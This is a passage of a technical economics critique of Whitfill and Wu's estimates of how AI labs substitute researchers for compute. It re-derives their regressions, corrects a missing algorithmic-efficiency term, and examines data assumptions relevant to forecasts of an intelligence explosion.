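An estimate of 2.58 then means that compute per worker grew 2.58 times as fast, in logarithms, as its relative price. The calendar year would predict compute per worker about as well as the relative price does. Investors also offered labs far more money in this decade, and researchers found that larger models worked better, either of which could have led labs to buy more compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that growth in training compute explains much of the variation.

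Macroeconomists have long had this problem. Antràs (2004), in *Is the U.S. Aggregate Production Function Cobb-Douglas?*, ran the same regression of capital per worker on relative prices, using US data from 1948 to 1998. All the series drifted over time in a way that can produce a close fit between unrelated variables, a problem called spurious regression. Tests for a genuine long-run relationship between the series gave conflicting results depending on a technical setting. Antràs had 51 years of data, while the longest series in the AI panel has 11. The R² of 0.857, the share of variation that Whitfill and Wu's model accounts for, is therefore not very impressive.

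Adding year effects would be the standard response, but it would leave little variation to estimate from. DeepMind is the only company in the panel in the earliest years, so those rows would drop out. The estimate would then depend on differences between companies in the same year in what they paid researchers and which chips they used, which are among the entries that involved the most guesswork. The result might well be an unstable estimate with a wide interval, though it would be useful to see.

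### Cheaper experiments and the estimate of 0.89

The estimate in the last row of the table, 0.893, is the only one below 1, which puts it on the complements side. Whitfill and Wu describe the adjusted-price results as "qualitatively similar" to the main ones, but for raw compute this is wrong on its face. The estimate's interval includes 1 and widens to about 0.6 to 1.2 with the multiplier for four clusters, so the adjusted estimate is consistent with either complements or substitutes. The paper also does not explain how they adjusted the price.

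The explanation is almost certainly in the comments on Whitfill and Wu's forum post, where the same estimate and standard error appear, rounded to 0.89 and 0.10. A commenter had pointed out that when software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and that this also changes the theoretical conditions for an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu agreed that if the commenter was right, their raw-compute estimate was wrong, because research compute had been getting cheaper faster than GPU prices reflected.

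To correct for this, they needed a measure of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which is how much a given amount of compute achieves relative to a base year. They could not observe *A* at each company, so they assumed it doubled every eight months. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed over 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

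Whitfill and Wu then multiplied the relative price by *A* and ran the regression again. In the notation used here, their corrected equation was

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{A\,w}{r}$$

This equation is missing a term. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, the input to research is effective compute, *AK*, and a unit of it costs *r*/*A*. The company now minimizes *wL* + *rK* while reaching a target for *F*(*AK*, *L*). The problem is the same as before with *AK* in place of *K* and *r*/*A* in place of *r*, so the solution is

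$$\ln\frac{AK}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{A\,w}{r}$$

The equation in the thread has the correct right-hand side but leaves *A* out of the left. Moving it across gives

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + (\sigma - 1)\ln A$$

whereas the equation in the thread amounts to having σ ln *A* as the last term. The difference is −ln *A*.

The error is easy to see in the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is 1. A company with that technology always spends the same share of its budget on compute. If algorithms double in efficiency while wages and GPU prices don't change, the company should keep buying the same amount of compute per worker, and the equation with the missing term restored implies this. The equation in the thread implies that the company would double its compute per worker, which contradicts the fixed budget shares.

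Antràs derived the same term for the US economy. When technology makes capital and labor more productive at different steady rates, λ_K and λ_L, the regression needs an additional trend of (1 − σ)(λ_L − λ_K) per year. Setting λ_L to zero and λ_K to the growth rate of *A* turns this into (σ − 1) ln *A*. Antràs could not distinguish the US elasticity from 1 without this trend. When it was included, the basic regression of capital per worker gave 0.60, and most of the estimates from various methods were between 0.6 and 0.9.

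### Restoring the missing term

The calculation below estimates the σ that Whitfill and Wu would have found with the full equation. It appears in neither their paper nor the thread, and it is approximate because it uses their published estimates, not the underlying data.

The correct regression has ln(*AK*/*L*) on the left, which is ln(*K*/*L*) plus ln *A*. A regression slope for a sum is the sum of the separate slopes. One of these is known, since regressing ln(*K*/*L*) on ln(*Aw*/*r*) gave 0.893. Call the other δ, the slope from regressing ln *A* on ln(*Aw*/*r*). Then

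$$\sigma = 0.893 + \delta$$

Up to this point the result is exact. Finding δ requires an assumption, and the natural one is that the variables mostly follow steady trends. In that case δ is the fraction of the growth in *Aw*/*r* that comes from *A*. The two published estimates are enough to work it out:

$$2.583 = \frac{g_{K/L}}{g_{w/r}}, \qquad 0.893 = \frac{g_{K/L}}{g_{w/r} + g_A}$$

where each *g* is a growth rate in logarithms. Dividing 0.893 by 2.583 shows that the ordinary relative price accounts for about 35% of the growth in *Aw*/*r*. Algorithms account for the other 65%, so δ is about 0.65 and σ is about 1.55.

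A rough check with outside figures gives a similar answer. If wages were flat, chip price-performance improved by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (the rate Cottier and colleagues used), and *A* doubled every eight months, δ would be 0.76 and σ about 1.65. Restoring the missing term therefore raises the estimate from 0.89 to about 1.5 or a little higher, which makes the inputs substitutes again. Whitfill and Wu describe the adjusted result as qualitatively similar, and they may be right, though the number they printed does not support that description.

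The standard error of the corrected estimate is unknown, and real data depart from smooth trends. Anyone with Whitfill's posted data file could settle both points by rerunning the regression with *AK*/*L* on the left-hand side.

### How much depends on the growth of algorithms

The assumed eight-month doubling time is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, lists estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The highest covers the whole process of building a model, while the eight-month figure covers only pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. The paper also reports that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining performance by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, close to the 2.8-fold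 implied by doubling every eight months.

The table applies the same trend calculation to different rates. It takes the growth of compute per worker (about 4.1-fold a year) and of the relative price (about 1.7-fold a year) from the two published estimates.

| Assumed growth of *A* | σ from the thread's equation | σ with the missing term |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 1.49 | 1.91 |
| 1.8-fold (doubling every 14 months) | 1.24 | 1.76 |
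| 2.8-fold (doubling every 8 months) | 0.89 | 1.55 |
| 5.3-fold (doubling every 5 months) | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 10-fold a year | 0.50 | 1.30 |

With the equation from the thread, the conclusion changes from substitutes to complements as the assumed rate of algorithmic progress rises, and it does so at a rate within Ho and colleagues' interval. With the full equation, faster algorithmic progress moves σ towards 1 but never below it, as long as compute per worker grew faster than its relative price. This result is the part of the calculation least sensitive to the exact numbers.

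A single steady rate is still a crude description of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the gains depend heavily on scale. At small scales the total gain was far lower, perhaps 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 operations. At 2023 levels of compute, the paper attributes 72% of the measured improvement (in logarithms) to the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data.

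This matters because labs run many experiments at small scale. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for small experiments more slowly than for large training runs, the appropriate growth rate for *A* is nearer the top of the table, where σ is higher. Progress in occasional leaps also weakens the calculation's assumption of smooth trends. The eight-month figure comes from language models, whereas much of DeepMind's work in the early years of the panel was on game-playing systems.

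Growth in compute per worker can reflect either substitution in response to prices or a change in technology, and steady trends in the two look alike. Better figures for *A* would only partly solve this problem. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, used simulated data to study when economists can separate the two, and found that estimating the production function together with the cost-minimization conditions works better than estimating a single equation. Whitfill and Wu estimate a single equation. They could not also estimate the production function, because their panel has no measure of how much research each company produced each year.

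The same trends show how much technology would have to explain if labor and compute were complements. With a σ of 0.7, relative prices would account for only about a quarter of the growth in compute per worker. The rest would require a unit of compute to become about 30 times less useful for research every year, or researchers to become 30 times more productive relative to compute, and neither is believable. If σ were zero, compute would only need to become about four times less useful each year. An experiment near the size of the largest models did take several times more compute each year because the models kept growing, although algorithms clearly did not get worse at that rate.

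## The estimate with frontier experiments: labor and compute as complements

The raw-compute version of the model assumes that a given amount of compute was as useful to research in 2024 as in 2014. Whitfill and Wu thought this might be wrong, because a lab may have to test an idea near the size of its largest model to find out whether the idea will improve that model, and the largest models have grown enormously. An amount of compute that was once enough for a convincing experiment may now only be enough for one too small to be informative. Their second version therefore combines labor with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models.

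### Counting experiments instead of compute

Write *K* for research compute, as before, and *T* for training compute. The number of frontier experiments is

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

The ratio *K*/*T* is the number of full-sized training runs that the research compute could cover. The factor *x*, which is at least 1, measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of full size, *x* is 1,000, and a company with equal amounts of research and training compute can run 1,000 useful experiments instead of one. Whitfill and Wu assume that better algorithms make research compute and training compute more effective by the same factor, so the number of experiments doesn't change.

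(*T* is a company's total for all the models it released in a year, not the size of its largest run. A lab that released several models in one year therefore appears to have a larger frontier than it really had.)

Each experiment uses *T*/*x* units of compute and costs *rT*/*x*. The company's problem is the same as in the raw-compute version, with experiments in place of compute and the cost of an experiment in place of the price of compute:

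$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{rT/x}$$

Substituting *xK*/*T* for *E* and collecting terms gives

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \left[\sigma\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - (1-\sigma)\ln x\right] + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln T$$

If *x* is fixed, everything in the brackets is constant, so Whitfill and Wu do not need to know how well labs extrapolate. They change the regression only by adding the logarithm of training compute as a control. They take the slope on relative prices as their estimate of σ.

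The new term shows how the size of models affects the mix of people and compute. If σ is below 1, larger models lead a lab to use more research compute per worker, because it can't do without the experiments and each one needs more compute. If σ is above 1, they lead it to rely more on people. If σ equals 1, the term vanishes and the two versions are the same.

### An estimate below zero

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.103 from the same 27 firm-years. The clustered standard error is 0.176, and the Monte Carlo standard error, which also allows for errors in the data, is 0.419.

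A negative σ is impossible in the model. It would mean that a company runs more experiments per researcher when experiments become more expensive relative to researchers, which no cost-minimizing company would do. In the CES formula, a negative σ requires a ρ above 1. The mix that satisfies the equation is then the most expensive way to produce a given amount of research, and the company would spend less by using only researchers or only experiments.

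Whitfill and Wu therefore interpret the estimate as zero plus statistical error. The conventional 95% interval is about −0.45 to 0.24, of which only 0 to 0.24 is possible. The Monte Carlo standard error widens the interval to about −0.9 to 0.7, with an upper end close to the 0.7 that Epoch took from manufacturing. Using the larger multiplier for four clusters widens the two intervals to about −0.7 to 0.5 and −1.4 to 1.2, and only the last of the four includes 1.

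They ran the same checks as for raw compute. The intervals in the table use the clustered or ordinary standard error and the conventional multiplier.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ | Standard error | Monte Carlo standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firm-years | 27 | −0.103 | 0.176 | 0.419 | −0.45 to 0.24 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | −0.769 | 0.464 | 0.567 | −1.7 to 0.1 |
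| Without 2024 | 23 | −0.129 | 0.128 | 0.418 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| DeepMind alone | 11 | −0.007 | 0.281 | 0.422 | −0.6 to 0.5 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | −0.127 | 0.116 | 0.155 | −0.35 to 0.1 |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 0.126 | 0.384 | not given | −0.6 to 0.9 |

All six estimates are well below 1, so Whitfill and Wu's description of the results as qualitatively similar is fair here. But five of the six are negative, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is far enough below zero to be a concern, although its interval just includes zero.

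Two of the checks are weaker than they look. The adjusted prices account for better algorithms getting more out of the same compute, but algorithmic efficiency cancels out in this version, so the correct price is the unadjusted one. We therefore learn little from the small change from −0.103 to −0.127.

The last row uses local wages for skilled workers to isolate changes in pay that the labs did not cause. This gives the only estimate that the model allows. The method requires local wages to predict the labs' relative prices. Economists often check this with the first-stage F-statistic and treat values under 10 as a warning. The F-statistic was about 125 in the raw-compute version but is 9.9 here, because local wages explain much less of the remaining variation in relative prices once the regression accounts for training compute.

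### How the same spending gives two answers

A made-up example shows the reason for the disagreement. Suppose a lab spends $10 million on 100 researchers and another $10 million on research compute. Some years later, wages are the same, compute is ten times cheaper, and the largest models take 100 times as much compute to train. The lab now spends $20 million on 200 researchers and $200 million on research compute. Researchers' share of its research budget has fallen from half to 9%.

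In the raw-compute version, the price of compute fell tenfold relative to wages. The lab has 200 times as much research compute and twice as many researchers, so compute per researcher rose 100-fold. Since 100 is 10², σ is 2. The lab bought so much more compute that its spending on compute grew faster than its spending on researchers despite the fall in relative price, as happens when the two are substitutes.

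In the frontier-experiments version, the price of an experiment rose instead of falling. A full-sized experiment needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. The lab can run twice as many of these experiments and has twice as many researchers. The number of experiments per researcher therefore stayed the same even though experiments became ten times as expensive relative to wages, which gives a σ of zero.

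At the real labs, compute became much cheaper, but models grew faster than prices fell, so the cost of training the largest ones rose about 2.5-fold a year. Wages rose much more slowly, and the share of spending that went to people fell. Whether that indicates that labor and compute are substitutes or complements depends on whether the labs were responding to the falling price of compute or the rising cost of training the largest models.

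### What the one-third assumption does

The made-up lab doubled its number of frontier experiments. In the panel, that number is the same in every row, because the one-third assumption fixes *K*/*T* at 1/3. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that if the true ratio changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong and this one "could be badly wrong".

A little algebra, which is not in their paper, shows what the regression measures as a result. Call the slope on relative prices *b*₁ and the slope on training compute *b*₂. Putting *T*/3 in place of *K* turns the regression into

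$$\ln T - \ln 3 - \ln L = \text{constant} + b_1\ln\frac{w}{r} + b_2\ln T$$

and moving headcount to the left gives

$$\ln L = \text{constant} - b_1\ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-b_2)\ln T$$

Research compute no longer appears in the regression, which relates a company's headcount to relative prices and training compute. The estimate of σ is the slope on relative prices with its sign reversed. An estimate of −0.103 means that when wages rose 10% relative to the price of compute, companies had about 1% more staff than their training compute alone would predict. In the sample from 2020 onwards, the same rise went with almost 8% more staff.

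This suggests that the negative estimates may arise because AI companies were hiring quickly while compute was getting cheaper. Recorded training compute is jumpy and stays flat in years without a major release, so it tracks a company's growth imperfectly. Relative prices follow a smoother trend and can pick up some of the headcount growth that training compute misses. That would push the estimate of σ down, whatever the real relationship between people and experiments.

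The R² of 0.982 is also much less impressive than it looks. A close fit is almost guaranteed because training compute is on both sides of the original equation and varies far more than headcount does.

#### A test the paper does not report

The model also implies that the slope on relative prices should be σ and the slope on training compute should be 1 − σ, so the two should sum to 1. Whitfill and Wu could check this, but they report only the first slope and no test of the sum.

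If *b*₁ is −0.103, then *b*₂ should be 1.103. In the headcount equation, this would mean that companies employed slightly fewer people as their training compute grew, when in fact they employed many more. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the panel's headcounts for OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. Relative prices can't account for much of that growth with a slope of only 0.103, so *b*₂ is almost certainly below 1 and *b*₁ + *b*₂ is below 0.9.

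We can roughly estimate how far below 1 the sum of the slopes falls by using the growth rates behind the raw-compute estimate. Those were about 4.1-fold a year for compute per worker and about 1.7-fold for the relative price. If headcount grew between 1.4-fold and twofold a year, the slopes sum to between 0.6 and 0.75. A formal test of whether the sum equals 1 would take a single line of code, but with so few companies it might not reject that value.

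A researcher could also impose the restriction and see what σ comes out. On steady trends, with the number of experiments constant, the answer is

$$\sigma = \frac{g_L}{g_L + g_{K/L} - g_{w/r}}$$

where each *g* is a growth rate in logarithms. With the same range for headcount growth, σ is between about 0.3 and 0.45. People and frontier experiments are still complements, but they are no longer close to perfect complements.

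As long as headcount is growing, the formula gives a σ below 1 whenever compute per worker grew faster than its relative price. On steady trends, the raw-compute estimate is above 1 under the same condition. Given the one-third assumption, any set of growing labs for which raw compute looks like a substitute for labor would therefore make frontier experiments look like a complement, so the second result adds very little independent evidence of a bottleneck.

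#### If the ratio really changed

The true ratio of research to training compute was probably not constant. Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI implies that the ratio had risen about eightfold by 2024 from the rough estimate for the period around GPT-3. If spending is roughly proportional to compute, the number of frontier experiments OpenAI could run also grew about eightfold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

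Such a rise would strengthen the case for complements, because OpenAI would have been running more frontier experiments even as each one became much more expensive. If headcount doubled every year, allowing for this growth in experiments lowers σ in the trend calculation from about 0.45 to about 0.1. If headcount grew only 1.4-fold a year, σ becomes negative again, which would suggest that something other than prices was driving the labs' choices.

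Correcting the published estimate could raise or lower it. Whitfill and Wu do not constrain the two slopes, so the size of the error depends on how the missing changes in the ratio moved with relative prices, holding training compute constant. Nobody outside the companies has the yearly figures needed to measure this.

### Choosing between the versions

When they first published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill and Wu wrote that they would pick the frontier-experiments version if they had to choose. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, the size of a company's models would not affect its mix of people and research compute, so adding training compute to the regression should not change the slope on relative prices. The slope fell from 2.58 to −0.10. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck in an intelligence explosion, but they didn't change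 their minds by much because of the problems with the data.

A footnote to the post acknowledged that this argument is far from conclusive. If both versions are wrong, adding a control can take the estimate further from the truth. In the paper, which is more neutral, Whitfill and Wu repeat the argument about the control but also note that the raw-compute version has relatively better data. They write that it is not obvious which version is correct.

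The argument about the control is weaker than the footnote suggests, because research compute in the panel is training compute divided by three. Suppose the raw-compute version is right, but one company's training compute for 2019 is recorded at twice its true value. Its compute per worker is then doubled too, so the two variables rise together in the data. Enough errors like this will give training compute a large slope and change the slope on relative prices, even if model size has no effect on research. The same thing happens if a lab raises a lot of money and buys more compute of every kind before it has time to hire. We should therefore expect a large change in the slope on relative prices in this panel under either version.

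A real test would need research compute measured separately from training compute. In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call the 2025 findings "inconclusive" and say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. That seems to me to describe the regressions correctly, though arguments about how labs find new algorithms can still make one version more plausible than the other.

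### How large experiments need to be

The two versions are the ends of a range. Suppose that a useful experiment needs compute in proportion to *T*^θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The regression becomes

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + \theta(1-\sigma)\ln T$$

If θ is 0, as in the raw-compute version, an experiment of a given size stays useful however large models become. If θ is 1, experiments must grow as fast as the largest models. Values in between mean that researchers get better at extrapolating as models grow, so *x* rises over time. The two slopes would give estimates of both σ and θ if there were good data on research compute. Without such data, evidence about θ has to come from the history of algorithms.

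Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable ideas need large experiments. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature on language models and tested several improvements on a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. They measured each improvement by how much extra compute it would take to get the same result without it. Three techniques that help at any scale were together worth about 3.5 times the compute. The transformer, which they class as scale-dependent, was worth 10 to 50 times the compute at large scale. Josephson estimates that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gains.

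The evidence is weak in places. The team ran its experiments at a single small scale and relied on the literature for results at larger scales. Nearly all the scale-dependent advances it found were the transformer and its derivatives, so the 99% mostly reflects one invention. The team also measured how well a model predicts text, which leaves out the later stages of training.

Another problem with using these results to support a θ near 1 is that an idea may help mainly at large scale and still be discoverable at small scale. A comment on the copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* on the forum LessWrong points out that researchers originally found the three largest advances it discusses with experiments of around 10^19 operations. These advances were the transformer, mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each input) and multi-query attention (which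 saves memory). Frontier training runs are about ten million times larger. If labs could reliably identify the best ideas with such small experiments, *x* would be about ten million.

But finding an idea is easier than knowing whether it will work in a much larger model. Researchers introduced multi-query attention in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint. According to Josephson, its benefits became clear only as models grew. Neither the comment nor Josephson's experiments show whether careful analysis of small runs could have predicted those benefits, which is the question that determines *x*.

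### Scarcer experiments without slower progress

Davidson considered the frontier-experiments argument before Whitfill and Wu made their estimate. In his note for Forethought, he imagined a skeptic who accepts that better algorithms allow more experiments of a given kind but argues that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, such as those using 1% of a lab's compute. With fixed hardware, the number of such experiments is also fixed.

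Davidson replied that labs may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of their compute. He also argued that if near-frontier experiments were a true bottleneck, as the skeptic claims, algorithmic progress should already have slowed down. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen significantly. Yet he saw no sign of a slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues likewise describe the historical rate of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady.

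This seriously challenges a σ of zero. With perfect complements, hiring more people could not have made up for a fall in the number of experiments once experiments were the scarce input. A σ of about 0.5 would be easier to defend, since labs also hired many more researchers over the decade.

The argument depends on counting experiments across the whole world. A company that spends 100 times as much on its largest model can also spend 100 times as much on experiments, in which case its own count does not fall. OpenAI's count seems to have risen, if the rough comparison between the GPT-3 period and 2024 is correct. If progress comes mainly from a few leading labs, experiments may not have become scarcer at those labs.

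Josephson answers Davidson differently, arguing that the experiments leading labs now call small may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which would have been a vast amount of compute a few years ago. Experiments of that size could reveal which ideas depend on scale while remaining far smaller than a full training run. This would explain why progress continued with few full-sized experiments, but it also implies that the necessary experiments have been growing. In the notation above, *x* can be very large while θ is still well above 0.

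Past progress may also have depended on the growth of training compute itself. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which an AI system's capabilities *C* depend on algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T* as

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

Better algorithms help only as long as *A* is below *T*. While labs keep scaling up, each increase in training compute allows further gains from algorithms, so progress can look steady even if experiments are becoming scarcer. If training compute stops growing, capabilities stall at *T*², however good the algorithms become. Training compute grew rapidly during Davidson's decade of steady progress, so that decade can't show what would happen on fixed hardware.

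### If a lab stops making its models larger

Frontier experiments came to need more compute because labs chose to train larger models. In a footnote to a forum reply, Whitfill and Wu noted that a lab does not have to do this and could perhaps freeze the frontier, though they left the idea for further thought. A commenter agreed and added that the lab could then train models of a fixed capability with less and less compute, at least for a while.

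The change undoes the cancellation in the count of experiments. Let *T*₀ be the compute that a model of the chosen capability needs with today's algorithms, and let *A* be algorithmic efficiency relative to today. Such a model later needs only *T*₀/*A*, so

$$E = x\,\frac{AK}{T_0}$$

and the number of experiments grows with *A* even if the lab buys no new chips. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the lab can run about 2.8 times as many each year. *E* would then no longer be a fixed input during a software intelligence explosion, and a low σ would be much less of an obstacle. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* makes a related point about the CES formula itself, which describes how inputs combine within one period and leaves out the way accumulated ideas make the same inputs more productive later.

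The skeptic can reply that a lab trying to build more capable systems has to experiment on more capable systems. Experiments on low-compute copies of an older model may help a lab reduce that model's compute needs further, but be much less useful for finding out what improves its successor. The panel provides no evidence on how much the two kinds of findings overlap, because all four companies greatly increased their training compute over the period.

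DeepSeek is a partial example of what a lab does when chips are scarce. Under export controls, it trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's strong performance to algorithmic improvements, but adds that the most important ones work best at scale. DeepSeek still had enough compute to train a model with 671 billion parameters, so it was short of compute only compared with its richest competitors.

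Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the bias towards large scale may be a product of the scaling era. Labs that expect to have far more compute next year have little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of small runs. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might redirect their efforts to such algorithms, as academic labs already do to some extent. In that case, these companies' data from 2014 to 2024 would overstate how much research depends on frontier-sized experiments.

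## Whether lab spending reveals what labs need

Both regressions estimate what labs need from what they buy. This works only if each lab can buy as much labor and compute as it likes at known prices and chooses the cheapest mix. Economists often have no better evidence, and the assumption remains common in this field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later model of automated research, also assumes that a profit-maximizing developer divides labor and compute to get the most research. But the assumption does not fit well with labs that double or triple their staff every year and rent computers from their own investors.

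### The ninefold gap

In terms of total spending, the condition for the cheapest mix is

$$\frac{wL}{rK} = \frac{\varepsilon_L}{\varepsilon_K}$$

where ε is the percentage gain in research from 1% more of an input. A lab's spending on people relative to compute should therefore match the relative gains from adding more of each.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the two sides of this equation for Anthropic, guessing that doubling its researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its GPUs would raise it only 1.18-fold. These guesses imply Cobb-Douglas elasticities of 0.58 and 0.24, a ratio of about 2.5. But the commenter estimated that Anthropic spends only about 0.28 times as much on wages as on research compute, so the two sides differ about ninefold. The commenter thought Whitfill and Wu's results were more likely due to a broken assumption than to a true σ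 as extreme as 2.58 or −0.10.

The commenter wasn't sure whether the problem would survive outside the Cobb-Douglas case, but it does. In a CES function, if labor's share of the budget is *s*, doubling labor and doubling compute multiply research effort by

$$\left[s\,2^{\rho} + (1-s)\right]^{1/\rho} \quad\text{and}\quad \left[(1-s)\,2^{\rho} + s\right]^{1/\rho}$$

For every value of ρ, a cost-minimizing lab gains more from doubling the input that takes the larger share of its budget. A lab that spends more on compute than on people therefore gains more from doubling its compute. The commenter's guesses are inconsistent with Anthropic's spending for any σ, so either the guesses are wrong or Anthropic is not using the cheapest mix of inputs at the recorded prices.

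Parker Whitfill accepted that the cost-minimization problem might be misspecified, but offered better spending figures. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7. That ratio reduces the gap to about 3.6-fold. Nobody has measured how much output rises when a lab doubles its researchers or its GPUs, and different guesses could close the rest of the gap. OpenAI's spending would be about right if doubling researchers raised output 1.26-fold and doubling GPUs raised it 1.40-fold.

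The ratio of 0.7 is uncertain. Research compute was $2 billion on the two-year amortization schedule that Epoch AI assumes, or about $4.5 billion counting everything except the final runs of released models. The $700 million labor figure covers only salaries. If salaries are 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume, the full cost of staff was $1.75 billion. The table shows the gap that remains under each combination of these compute and labor figures, using the commenter's ratio of 2.5.

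| Research compute, 2024 | Gap with $0.7 billion in salaries | Gap with $1.75 billion in total pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| $2 billion | 7.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
| $4.5 billion | 16-fold | 6.4-fold |

Figures that include stock-based pay exist for other companies. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first three quarters of 2025, a ratio of 0.34. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of that year, a ratio of 0.39. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch could not separate staff from other costs, but together they came to $2.9 billion, against $4.1 billion for R&D compute. Anthropic's ratio was at most about 0.7, though Epoch calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. These ratios count all staff, not just researchers, and all R&D compute, including final runs, so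 the errors partly cancel.

The commenter's guesses would leave a gap of at least 3.5-fold at Anthropic and six- to sevenfold at the Chinese companies. OpenAI's accounting probably isn't the cause of the gap, though the gap still depends on one person's guesses about output.

### When a gap would bias σ

A gap like this does not bias σ if it stays the same size. Suppose that another researcher really costs a lab *m* times as much, relative to compute, as the recorded prices imply. The raw-compute equation becomes

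$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + \sigma\ln m$$

If *m* is constant at each company, the company's own intercept absorbs it. Cunningham and colleagues make the related point that even when labs fail to minimize costs, their spending still reflects their beliefs about what each input is worth. A constant error in those beliefs would change the intercept but not the slope.

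If ln *m* rises by *b* for every unit of ln(*w*/*r*), however, the regression gives σ(1 + *b*) instead of σ. In the worst case, *m* was 1 in 2014 and the whole gap opened by 2024, while relative prices rose about 1.7-fold a year, the rate implied by the two published raw-compute estimates. The true σ behind the estimate of 2.58 would then be about 2.1 if the gap were 3.6-fold and about 1.8 if it were ninefold, so labor and compute would still be substitutes in both cases.

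The estimate from 2020 onwards, 1.49, is much more fragile. If the gap opened entirely between 2020 and 2024, the true σ would be about 0.93 with a 3.6-fold gap and 0.73 with a ninefold one. Both values are below 1, which would make researchers and compute complements, so this objection could reverse the result for the years that best represent today's labs.

The frontier-experiments version has the same extra term, σ ln *m*, so its bias is also proportional to σ. If the true σ is zero, labs do not respond to prices, so errors in those prices do not bias the estimate. A true σ of 0.5 would look like zero only if hidden costs completely cancelled the recorded changes in relative prices, with training compute held fixed, which seems unlikely.

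### What could have opened the gap

The commenter proposed several causes, and Whitfill suggested bulk discounts as another. Most of these would make *m* grow over the decade, which would raise the raw-compute estimate.

Labs got some of their compute through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic and OpenAI's similar relationship with Microsoft. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, lists Microsoft computing credits among OpenAI's non-cash expenses. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's $19.18 billion in R&D spending in 2025 went to Microsoft. A lab can't pay salaries with computing credits, so it will use more compute per researcher than market prices would justify. These deals expanded as compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, which makes estimates of σ too high.

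It is harder to tell which way pay in equity biases the estimate of σ. The commenter noted that equity in these companies was worth hundreds of times more than in 2017 and that employees received most of their pay in it. If the recorded wages miss a growing part of pay, the estimate is too high. But hiring decisions depend on the value of the shares when the lab grants them, and much of the later gain was a windfall for people who had already joined. A lab short of cash may also consider its own shares cheaper than cash, which would work in the opposite direction.

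New staff also need training and managers, and a lab can only absorb so many at once. The commenter thought this affected OpenAI and Anthropic most since 2021, when both were growing very fast. Whitfill agreed that such adjustment costs would bias σ, especially if they mattered only from 2021 to 2024. A lab that hasn't had time to hire looks like one that has replaced people with compute, so the bias is again upward.

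Whitfill suggested adding earlier labor as a control. This would help distinguish the two kinds of lab, but a one-year lag would remove each company's first year from the sample. Only 23 observations would remain, and DeepSeek, which has a single row, would drop out entirely.

Bulk discounts are a smaller concern. If the largest buyers pay less per chip, their price of compute fell further than list prices did, and the estimate of σ is too high. Whitfill said that data on how Nvidia discounts large orders would help. Even a discount that grew from nothing to half price over the decade would lower the estimate only from 2.58 to about 2.3.

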